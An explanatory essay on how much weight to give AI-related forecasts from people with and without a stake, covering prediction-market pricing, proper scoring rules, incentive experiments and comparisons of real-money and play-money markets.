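# Are forecasts about AI informative when the forecasters have nothing at stake?

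## What it means to have a stake in a forecast

Many forecasts about the future of artificial intelligence are public. Traders on the website Manifold bet play money on whether an AI system will pass a given test by a given date. Volunteers on Metaculus, a forecasting site, enter probabilities and earn points. Research institutes survey experts and publish the averages. Most of these forecasters have little to gain or lose from the outcome.

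Other people have a lot to gain or lose. An insurer that covers a company's AI failures has to pay when they happen, an investor who lends for thirty years has to guess what the economy will be like in the 2050s, and the head of an AI company may own billions of dollars of its shares. They rarely publish probabilities, but their prices and public statements depend partly on what they expect, so readers can try to infer their forecasts.

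"Having a stake" in a forecast can mean any of four things: a reward for accuracy, exposure to the outcome, private information, or power over what happens. Unless we specify which one we mean, it is hard to say whether the natural tendency to trust an insurer over a volunteer is justified.

### Four things in one word

An accuracy reward is money, points or standing that depends on how accurate a forecast proves to be. Manifold's traders can't exchange its currency, mana, for dollars, and the company describes them as competing for prestige and a sense of progression. Manifold tried a cash version but shut it down in 2025 because too few people used it. Polymarket, a crypto-based exchange, pays winnings in real money.

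Outcome exposure is what a person gains or loses from the event itself, apart from any bet or score. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds about 240.6 million of its shares. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) valued them at $14.2 billion, based on the share price in the last private funding round. If demand for AI collapses, his shares will lose value regardless of what he predicted.

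A person can have private information without having a stake. But people with a stake often know more than outsiders, so their accuracy can be wrongly credited to the stake. In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Prosecutors allege that he looked up confidential company data, risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket questions and made some $1.2 million. In September the defence asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, Gizmodo reported, citing Wired. If the allegations against Spagnuolo are true, his forecasts were good because he had seen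 confidential data, and the money explains only why he bet on them.

A forecaster has power over the outcome when they can make the forecast come true or false. Brian Armstrong, the CEO of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call in October 2025 by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders had bet $84,000 on which words would come up during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), and Armstrong could settle those bets without placing one himself. AI executives have the same kind of power on a larger scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's founders to keep largely running the company through a special class of share, so when one of them predicts what Anthropic will build next year, they are partly describing what they plan to build.

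The table sets out the usual case for each kind of forecaster.

| Forecaster | Accuracy reward | Outcome exposure | Private information | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold trader | Mana and standing, no cash | Usually slight; large for traders who work at AI companies | Sometimes | Usually none, though whoever creates a question also rules on the answer |
| Polymarket trader | Cash | Varies; some may bet to offset a loss elsewhere | Sometimes | Rarely |
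| Paid tournament forecaster | Prize money or fees, and a track record | Slight | Seldom | None |
| Insurer | Indirect: profit when premiums cover losses | Large: it pays the claims | Claims records, applicants' disclosures | Some, through the conditions it sets |
| AI company's chief executive | Little beyond reputation | Very large | A great deal | A great deal |
| Bond investor | Trading profit | Large: bonds lose value when interest rates rise | Little | Almost none |

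The tournament forecaster and the chief executive are near opposites, and ranking them on a single scale of "skin in the game" would be odd. The play-money traders in the top row may also have more at stake than that label suggests. In a 2025 letter to its investors, Manifold reported that a significant fraction of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few trading firms. A Manifold trader who works at OpenAI may have more exposure to AI, and know more about it, than an outsider betting thousands of dollars on Polymarket.

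### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents. To a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance, it is worth 70 cents on average, so the trader expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes the price down. People treat the price at which buying and selling balance as the crowd's probability, so they read 62 cents as 62%.

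Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, found that a market price pins down traders' beliefs only loosely. In the model, traders care only about expected winnings, so each spends a whole budget on whichever side seems underpriced. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 75 cents and a "no" contract costs 25 cents. The market issues equal numbers of both, so three quarters of the money must be spent on "yes". If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders must then think the chance is above 75%. The price doesn't show how far above, so the average belief could be as low as 56% (if a quarter of traders put the chance at zero and the rest put it just over 75%) or as high as 94% (if a quarter put it just under 75% and the rest are certain).

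Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered by giving the traders some caution. In their main model an extra dollar matters less to a trader the richer that trader already is (logarithmic utility). A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q*, facing a price π, then buys

*y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, or sells if the figure is negative. Demand grows in proportion to the gap between belief and price, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the average is weighted by wealth. Other degrees of caution spoil the exact match, though usually not by much, and the gap is very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. It is largest near zero and one, which is unfortunate for anyone interested in AI catastrophe, where most of the numbers are small.

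Their result also requires that traders have no outcome exposure, meaning that the event can change their wealth only through the market. A programmer who fears losing work to AI might pay 40 cents for a contract they think is worth 30, because it would pay out just when they were short of money. If enough programmers do this, part of the price is an insurance premium.

Long waits for a payout also distort prices. In early 2022, Manifold's traders gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming US president. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) explains why nobody corrected this: a new user who staked an entire starting balance of 1,000 mana would move the price only to 2%, and would make 35 mana in profit two and a half years later. Manifold now lends traders mana against their open positions, which should help, but a bet on AI in 2040 would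 be tied up for far longer.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Arguments about what a price should mean eventually have to be checked against events. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 62% of contracts trading at 62 cents should pay out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this on 353 million trades from Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Political prices were too close to 50%. A political contract at 70 cents a week before the result had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Sports prices were close to right in the last two days. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi sports trades and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but markedly less so as expiry approached. Neither study has a category for AI, and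 since the errors differ so much between subjects, it would be rash to apply a correction from politics to an AI market.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 as a way to check forecasts and, as *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) notes, to pay forecasters a bonus for good ones.

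Suppose the true chance of the event is *p*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*².

Adding and subtracting *p*² turns this into

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The other term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. So a person who believes the chance is *p* and wants the lowest expected score should report *p*. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

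Many rewards that look sensible give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) opens its discussion with a rule that pays forecasters the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

### When a forecast is informative

A forecast is informative if combining it with what is already known, such as a base rate, lowers a reader's expected error. An informative forecast can still be biased.

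Suppose there are 100 questions about whether AI models will reach certain test scores by the end of the year. Half have a true chance of 10% and half a true chance of 50%, but the reader can't tell which are which and knows only that such things happen 30% of the time. Answering 30% to every question gives an average expected Brier score of 0.21, of which 0.17 is unavoidable. An enthusiast who can tell the two kinds apart but overstates every chance by 15 points answers 25% and 65%. The overstatement adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the unavoidable 0.17, for a better average score of 0.1925. The enthusiast's forecasts are therefore more useful to the reader than the base rate, even though they are badly calibrated and the base rate is perfectly calibrated.

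With a bias of 30 points, the enthusiast would have a Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the base rate's. A reader who knew about the bias could subtract 30 points from every answer and lower the score to 0.17, so this forecast is also informative. A forecast is informative exactly when some rule for combining it with existing knowledge, fixed before the outcomes are known, has a lower expected Brier score than the best use of that knowledge alone. Someone who answers 60% to every question doesn't meet this condition under any rule.

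In practice, a reader needs many settled questions to measure a bias. In the milder example, the enthusiast's advantage is only 0.0175 per question, while luck typically changes the difference between the two scores by about 0.25 on each question. The reader would need roughly 800 independent questions for the advantage to be two standard errors above zero.

### Two hard cases

A forecaster who is paid for accuracy and does not care what happens has a stake in accuracy but none in the outcome. That arrangement is close to ideal for anyone who wants to learn what the forecaster believes. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, defines "no stakes" in almost these terms, saying that a person has no stakes in a question when rewards of the proper kind reveal that person's actual belief.

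Tsakas shows how a stake in the outcome can distort a forecast, using the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within the year. Money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If she is paid according to the Brier score, she will therefore overstate his chance of recovery to earn more in the case where she values money more. Multiplying her true odds of 1 to 9 by 81 gives 9 to 1, so she reports 90%. She is not confused or wishful, and the scoring rule is proper by the usual definition. Her stake in the outcome is enough to make the forecast nearly useless to a reader who doesn't know how much more she would value the money if he recovered.

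Indifference does not guarantee honesty. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a scoring rule can stop being proper for people who dislike risk, and Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, shows that a forecaster who expects to speak again may gain by withholding information. An indifferent forecaster may also honestly report a belief based on very little knowledge.

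A stake gives a forecaster a reason to be accurate when the loss depends on the forecast. An insurer that puts the chance of a claim at 1% when it is really 5% charges too little and loses money that a better estimate would have saved. Human extinction would kill everyone, so in a literal sense a volunteer on Metaculus has as much at stake as the head of an AI company. But a volunteer who says 0.1% would lose the same thing as one who says 20%. A bet would not help, since nobody could collect.

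A forecaster with power over the outcome can have some stake in being right. An executive deciding whether to train a dangerous model, for example, has a selfish reason to get the risk right, because the decision may depend on it. But that reason applies to the estimate the executive acts on, which may differ from the figure given to a journalist or an investor. On questions like extinction, "no exposure" can only sensibly mean that the forecaster stands to gain or lose nothing that depends on whether the forecast was right.

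## The argument that people without a stake forecast badly

The case against forecasters with nothing at stake has four premises. People who lose nothing by being wrong put in less effort, and they are freer to say things they don't believe. A survey counts every answer equally, while a betting market gives more weight to confident, well-informed people because they bet more. And people who want to protect themselves against an event bet on it, which gives informed traders someone to profit from.

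The first three premises are about accuracy rewards. Only the fourth involves outcome exposure, and it relies on the exposed people's money rather than their opinions. So if the argument works, it is a reason to trust people who bet over people who answer surveys, but it gives little reason to trust the chief executive of an AI company.

### Effort

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster should report their true belief whatever the size of the reward. If a forecaster loses *k* euros for each point of Brier score, the expected loss is *k* times the expected score, so reporting the true belief minimises it for any positive *k*. This assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. A risk-averse forecaster will shade the report towards 50%, where the loss is the same whether or not the event happens, and more so as the stakes grow.

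The size of the reward does change how much research is worth doing. In the earlier example about AI test scores, a forecaster who can't tell the 10% questions from the 50% ones should answer 30%, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. Suppose 20 euros' worth of research would reveal which kind a question is, lowering the expected score to 0.17. If the reward is *k* euros per point, that improvement of 0.04 is worth 0.04*k* euros, so the research pays for itself only if *k* is above 500. At 10 euros a point, the improvement is worth 40 cents, so a forecaster who cares only about money should skip the research and answer 30%.

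Volunteers evidently care about something other than money. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared people who were paid nothing, a little or a lot for doing a task well. The most common result was that pay had no effect on average performance, although higher pay often made the answers less scattered. Paying people something instead of nothing was more likely to make a difference than raising their pay.

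Money helped most with tasks that require diligence. In one memory experiment, people who earned ten cents an item recalled an average of 12.0 items out of 28, against 9.8 for people on a flat fee. In a few judgement tasks, money seemed to hurt. In one experiment, people had to predict from students' grades who would win honours, and were given a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while those earning ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63%. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth expect many of these negative results to be controversial. Still, a base rate is also a simple formula, and a diligent forecaster might abandon a good one too.

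Their explanation is that effort works like labour and skill like capital, so extra effort helps only people who already have the skills the task needs. They cite an estimate from auction experiments that one session of experience improved bidding about as much as raising pay tenfold. The review is informal, and counting studies without a significant effect can miss a small but real effect.

Most of those experiments paid little, so a sceptic could say that none of them tested a proper stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested larger stakes in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. They gave 1,236 university students problems that people tend to get wrong. In one, students estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given that 1% of the women screened have it, that the test detects 80% of cancers and that it gives a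 false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 7.8%, but people usually guess far too high because they neglect the 1%.

Each student first worked on one kind of problem with no bonus, then on another kind with a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 ($130) for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income. It made students spend about 40% longer on each question than they did with no bonus, but in five of the six tasks their performance was not measurably better than with the small bonus. Even with the larger bonus, between 40% and 90% of the answers were wrong, depending on the task. Performance rose by about 0.2 standard deviations on the remaining task, a pair of trick questions such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball.

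Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by 25% and the large one to improve it by another 25%. They were badly wrong, even though they had some stake in the forecasts, with a $100 prize for the closest set of predictions.

Stakes may still affect how much effort people put into a forecast. The Nairobi problems took a few minutes each, and the students had every number they needed for the mammogram question. Participants could think harder, but they had nothing to look up. A person forecasting whether an AI model will pass a test by December can read technical reports, collect past scores and ask people who work on the models. The 20 euros in the example above pay for this kind of research, which these experiments barely test. Experiments on inflation forecasts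 come closer to testing it. *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment by Drobot and co-authors, who found that paying ordinary Americans for accuracy substantially reduced their forecast errors. However, some of that improvement may have come from people answering more honestly rather than working harder.

### Sincerity

Supporters of the American president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than the other party's supporters do, even when asked about official figures such as the unemployment rate. They might believe their answers, or they might only be showing support for their party. Paying people for correct answers helps to distinguish the two, because anyone who knowingly gives a wrong answer to support their party then gives up money.

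Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tried this in national surveys in 2004 and 2008, reported in *You Cannot be Serious*. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. The bias was 11.5 points among people paid nothing for correct answers and 6.1 among those paid $1 or $2 for each one. In similar experiments published the same year, John Bullock and three co-authors found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between the parties.

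A third group in the 2008 survey got no money but read a message about how important accurate answers were to the researchers. Their bias was 3.4 points, against 3.8 for the people earning money and 9.9 for the people who got neither. With only 200 to 250 people in each group, the survey was too small to show whether the message or the money works better. But the message reduced bias about as much as the money did, which counts against the view that only a stake makes people honest.

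Both effects look smaller across the wider literature. Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies, covering 242 survey questions, found that the gap between the parties shrank on average from about 19% of the answer scale to about 14% (PoliSciData, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*). The new answer is also not always more sincere. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) calls the evidence for insincerity limited and ambiguous. It argues that people often treat factual claims as interchangeable ways to justify a fixed loyalty, and drop a claim if making it carries a penalty.

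The best evidence on forecasts comes from Rholes and Wabitsch, who asked Americans to predict inflation a year ahead. They ran the survey in September 2024 and again in March 2025, before and after the change of president. Some participants were due a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on their accuracy. In the groups without accuracy payments, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% after a Republican took office, and Republicans' fell from 6.0% to minus 2.1%. It seems unlikely that many Republicans were really planning for falling prices. Paying for accuracy cut the gap between the two parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70%, and the difference between their averages was no longer statistically significant.

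That is a large effect for a few dollars, but it may not carry over to other questions about the economy. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of the same period suggesting that the parties' differing views of the economy may have been sincere.

None of these experiments asked about AI. People who have campaigned for or against AI regulation might well give a probability of disaster that suits their cause, much as partisans do when asked about inflation. Expertise may not prevent this. Prior and colleagues found that the most politically knowledgeable people were the most biased when they had no incentive to be accurate, but not when they had one.

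### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Rewarding accuracy can also make forecasters insincere. Most forecasting contests rank the entrants and reward the top few, rather than paying everyone according to their score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* why this encourages people to overstate what they believe.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same question, and the one with the lower Brier score wins a prize. The first thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects her rival to say 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which by her own estimate is a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which is an 80% chance. The Brier score is proper, so reporting 80% would minimise her expected score, but reporting 95% gives her a better chance of the prize.

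Contestants do behave this way. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, to predict American college basketball games. He told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks a single winner without any element of chance cannot make honesty strictly the best strategy for every forecaster. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two entrants, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other's. The forecaster in the example would have a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reported 80%, and a 49.4% chance if she reported 95%.

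Reporting honestly gives a forecaster barely one percentage point more chance of winning than exaggerating fairly wildly, and a prize that is close to a coin toss gives nobody a reason to do 20 euros' worth of research. Asking more questions reduces the problem. If the organisers hold a separate lottery on each independent question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches certainty as the number of questions grows.

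When interpreting tournament forecasts about AI, it therefore matters whether entrants earned money according to their scores or competed for a place at the top. Exaggeration by individuals doesn't necessarily make the average less accurate, however. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This can happen because honest forecasters who share the same background information all lean towards it, which makes their average too cautious.

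### More weight for the informed

A survey average gives a person who has studied a question for a year the same weight as a person who has just read it. In a market, each person decides how much to bet. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, that amount depends on the trader's wealth and the gap between the trader's belief and the price, so the model doesn't imply that informed traders will bet more. Two equally rich traders who both put the probability at 80% will bet the same amount, even if one has read every technical report and the other is guessing.

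Better-informed people gain influence over the market price in less direct ways. People who realise how little they know can treat the price as their own best guess and stay out. And over time, money moves to those who have been right. In the same model, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* who trades at a price π ends up with *yq*/π if the event happens and *y*(1 − *q*)/(1 − π) if it does not. If two traders have 100 euros each and believe the event is 80% and 40% likely, the price of a contract that pays one euro if it happens settles at their average, 60 cents. If the event happens, the first trader finishes with 133 euros and the second with 67, so the first trader's opinion counts for twice as much as the second's on the next question.

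Prediction markets give more influence to traders who have made money on earlier questions. Lucky guesses also make money, so this favors skilled forecasters reliably only over many settled questions. A market on what AI will be able to do in 2040 won't benefit until 2040, except from traders who made their money on earlier questions. The mechanism doesn't require real money. Manifold's play currency, mana, would also work, provided traders want more of it.

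*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a small experiment in which three AI models predicted whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only predicted yes or no, and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin", a fictional currency that bought nothing. Overall accuracy was 79.1% without bets and 81.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But the size of the bets was very informative. Predictions with bets of 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, while only two of the 170 predictions with bets of 40,000 or more were wrong.

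People may not behave like language models. The comparison also favors betting, because the models without coins could answer only yes or no and couldn't express doubt. Asking them for a probability might have revealed just as much as having them bet. Most published forecasts about AI are already probabilities, so a bet adds less information to them than it did in Todasco's experiment. A probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, but the size of a bet may not show that either, as the example of the two traders at 80% illustrates.

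### Hedgers and the no-trade theorem

The fourth premise starts from the puzzle of why anyone would bet against an informed person. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved what is now called the no-trade theorem. It applies to traders who have already shared out their risks as well as they can, do not enjoy risk, and agree about how to interpret any piece of evidence. If some of them then receive private information, and it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a certain trade (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), nobody can gain from that trade.

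Suppose Ben knows only that an event happens half the time, so a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth 50 cents to him. Ana, who may have inside knowledge, offers to buy one from him for 55 cents. If her only reason to buy is profit, she must know something that makes the contract worth more than 55 cents, so Ben should refuse. The same is true at 60 or 70 cents. Ana therefore can't make money from what she knows, so she had no financial reason to find it out.

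Ben can keep selling if enough buyers have outcome exposure, such as programmers who use a contract as insurance against losing work to AI. They will pay 55 cents for a contract worth 50 on average, and Ben can't tell them apart from Ana. He gains 5 cents on average when he sells to a programmer and loses 45 when he sells to Ana, who buys only if she knows the event will happen. If nine buyers in ten are programmers, he breaks even. The nine programmers lose 45 cents between them on average, which equals Ana's profit and pays for her research.

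Markets in wheat or jet fuel have natural hedgers of this kind, because farmers and airlines would rather lock in a price than gamble on it. Prediction markets mostly lack them, because a yes-or-no contract rarely matches a company's losses and a market with a few thousand dollars in it can't insure a business worth millions. Ordinary savers have no reason to trade in them either, because the average trader makes nothing before fees, while the average shareholder can expect a return.

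Gamblers can take the hedgers' place, since they will also accept losing money on average in exchange for something else they value. But they choose which subjects get traded. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), found that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sport, and that over 80% on Polymarket goes on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. AI had a few dozen markets, with $25 million in trades in total. Many are bets on which company's model will lead a popularity ranking in a given week, and he doubts that anyone could base a decision on the answers.

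Markets on important subjects can do even worse. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid case numbers, which averaged about $8,000 each. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and they did. Hospitals had plenty of exposure to Covid, but they did not trade in these markets.

More money does seem to go with more accurate forecasts in some markets. The Asterisk analysis covers 6,797 markets on potentially useful subjects. Among those that lasted at least 90 days, the ones with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets, which made up about three quarters of the sample, showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Even in the longer markets, the money may not be what improved the forecasts, since popular questions could be easier to predict.

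The theorem also has limited bearing on unpaid forecasters, because it assumes that people don't trade for enjoyment or because they disagree about what the evidence means. People on Manifold often trade for these reasons, with little to hedge. Anyone who wants a forecast badly enough can also subsidize trading by putting up the money that the losing side would otherwise provide.

### What survives

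The effort premise is strongest when a forecast depends on research that takes a lot of effort, and weak when it depends on clear thinking. An unpaid panel's forecast of next year's test scores may suffer if the panel didn't look anything up, but a bigger prize would not have corrected its neglect of base rates. People do answer insincerely, at least when they favor one side. Small payments reduce this, and asking for accuracy may work nearly as well, so the problem calls for careful surveys rather than ignoring surveys altogether. The weighting premise is sound for bettors with a long record of settled questions, whether they bet cash or tokens. The premise about hedgers explains why so little money goes into AI markets, but it doesn't show that volunteers' probabilities are wrong.

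## Real-money markets, play-money markets and unpaid forecasters compared

If having money at stake makes forecasts more accurate, real-money markets should be more accurate than play-money markets on the same questions. Researchers have tested this since 2003 with conflicting results, and several of them worked for a company with an interest in the answer.

### Football, films and the Dow

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, followed 208 American football games on two websites. TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange, used real money, with an average of $7,530 traded per contract. NewsFutures used play money, and the members with the most of it could bid for a few prizes each month worth a few hundred dollars. For each game, the researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

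The errors they report give a Brier score of 0.219 for TradeSports and 0.218 for NewsFutures. They also entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for the same games. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th, while the average of the contestants' answers ranked 39th. Emile Servan-Schreiber was the chief executive of NewsFutures, so he had a commercial interest in a finding that the two markets were about equally accurate.

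The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sites' prices differed by only 3.4 points on average. Suppose TradeSports' prices had matched the true probability of every result, so that the whole gap was NewsFutures' error. NewsFutures' expected Brier score would then be worse by the average squared gap, about 0.002. Over 208 games, luck typically changes the difference between the two scores by about 0.003. Even if the real-money prices were perfect, it would take some 1,750 games, or nearly seven seasons, to show convincingly that they were better. The experiment does show that people playing with tokens arrived at almost the same prices as people betting cash.

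Play-money traders may have predicted football well partly because bookmakers publish odds that anyone can copy. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) attributes this explanation to a follow-up study by Rosenbloom and Notz, which found no significant difference in accuracy between real-money and play-money markets on baseball, basketball and hockey. Real-money markets were significantly more accurate at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and on a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that where no public odds exist, well-informed people trade on the site where they can win real money. That is plausible for politics, but bookmakers also publish odds on tennis and golf.

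Gruca and colleagues compared play-money and real-money forecasts of the American box-office takings of 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, expecting the real-money forecasts to be more accurate. The play-money forecasts came from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a game with more than 1.5 million registered players, and the real-money ones from the Iowa Electronic Market, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. The average error was 31% for the play-money forecasts and 41% for the real-money ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Two of the three researchers worked at the University of Iowa, so the result went against their own university's market.

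This is weak evidence about the effect of money, because only people with a university affiliation could trade on the Iowa film markets, and nobody could invest more than $500. In nine of the 19 markets, every trader was a business student who had received $5 or $10 to trade with and had to make at least two trades for a course. The night before *Tears of the Sun* opened in 2003, Iowa's traders put the chance that it would take more than $60 million in four weeks at 87%. It took $41 million. A trader who expected the lower figure could have bought the winning contract for about 3 cents, but hardly anyone who knew the film business was allowed to trade.

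Deimer and Poblete (2010), in *Real-Money vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy in Online Prediction Markets*, analysed 44,169 trading observations from iPredict. This exchange offered both real-money and play-money contracts, so they did not have to compare different websites. Play money was slightly more accurate across all contracts, though not significantly, while real money was significantly more accurate on identical events. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the play-money contracts included more easy questions. Many trades share an outcome, so the number of independent tests was far smaller than 44,169.

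Of these four studies, the iPredict study deserves the most weight on the effect of cash, because it compared the same events on the same site. The others are reasonably consistent with it. Cash adds little when bookmakers have already done the research and published their odds, and it can't add much when the people with the knowledge aren't allowed to trade. This agrees with the earlier finding that rewards matter most when a forecast takes research.

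### Hypermind and the big exchanges

Servan-Schreiber later founded Hypermind, another play-money exchange. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers the 1,141 markets Hypermind has settled since 2014. Seventy percent were about elections and geopolitics, and most of the rest were about the economy. Their average Brier score was 0.119 at the midpoint of trading. The independent project Brier.fyi scored 259 Polymarket markets at 0.165 and 183 Kalshi markets at 0.199.

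Polymarket and Kalshi both did worst on sport, which Hypermind rarely lists. Servan-Schreiber therefore recalculated their averages using Hypermind's mix of topics, which improved their scores to 0.155 and 0.151. Hypermind was still ahead, but matching topics is a much weaker control than matching questions, because questions on the same topic can differ in difficulty. For example, a landslide election is easier to predict than a tied race. The iPredict study shows that a different choice of questions can reverse the result.

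The figure of 0.119 has another problem. When a question has several possible answers, Hypermind's calculation treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no forecast. Suppose ten candidates are standing and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 10% chance. The forecast for the winner scores 0.81 and the nine forecasts for the losers score 0.01 each, which averages 0.09. That is better than any of the three exchanges. About two in five of Hypermind's markets had three or more possible answers, so some of its lead may come from this arithmetic. But it can't explain everything, because Hypermind's yes-or-no markets alone averaged about 0.125. (That average covers the whole life of each market, including the last days, when the answer is often obvious.)

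Calibration was also similar. In groups of markets with similar prices, the price differed from the share of events that happened by an average of 1.8 points on Hypermind, 2.0 on Polymarket and 1.6 on Kalshi. Servan-Schreiber concludes that Hypermind's accuracy is very likely in the same range as that of the cash exchanges, and that people don't need to risk money to forecast well. The first conclusion seems fair. The second is true in that Hypermind's traders can't lose money, but they can win it. Hypermind has paid its best traders €72,000 over twelve years, in proportion to their play-money profits. That is about €63 per market, which is tiny next to the sums on Polymarket. Camerer and Hogarth's review suggested that introducing pay matters more than raising it, so a small prize fund might provide most of the benefit.

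### Central banks and the 2024 election

The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared their forecasts with Polymarket's prices on 25 interest-rate meetings at four central banks. Both gave probabilities that the bank would raise, hold or cut its rate. Averaged by meeting, the superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126 (lower is better), and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of the 1,756 days with forecasts from both.

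Karvetski works for Good Judgment. The sample is effectively smaller than 1,756 daily comparisons, because they share only 25 outcomes and central banks often respond to the same events. But this is a better comparison than Hypermind's, because the questions were identical and Karvetski included every day with data from both sources. The superforecasters are professionals with a record to protect, so the comparison doesn't test people with nothing at stake. They could also look at Polymarket before they answered.

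The 2024 American election allowed a comparison between real-money exchanges of very different sizes. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) covers more than 2,500 markets and over $2 billion in trades from the last five weeks of the campaign. On PredictIt, a small exchange with tight limits on individual bets, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest of the three. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that betting limits could explain this pattern by stopping a few rich traders from dominating the price, but that the exchanges differ in too many other ways to prove it.

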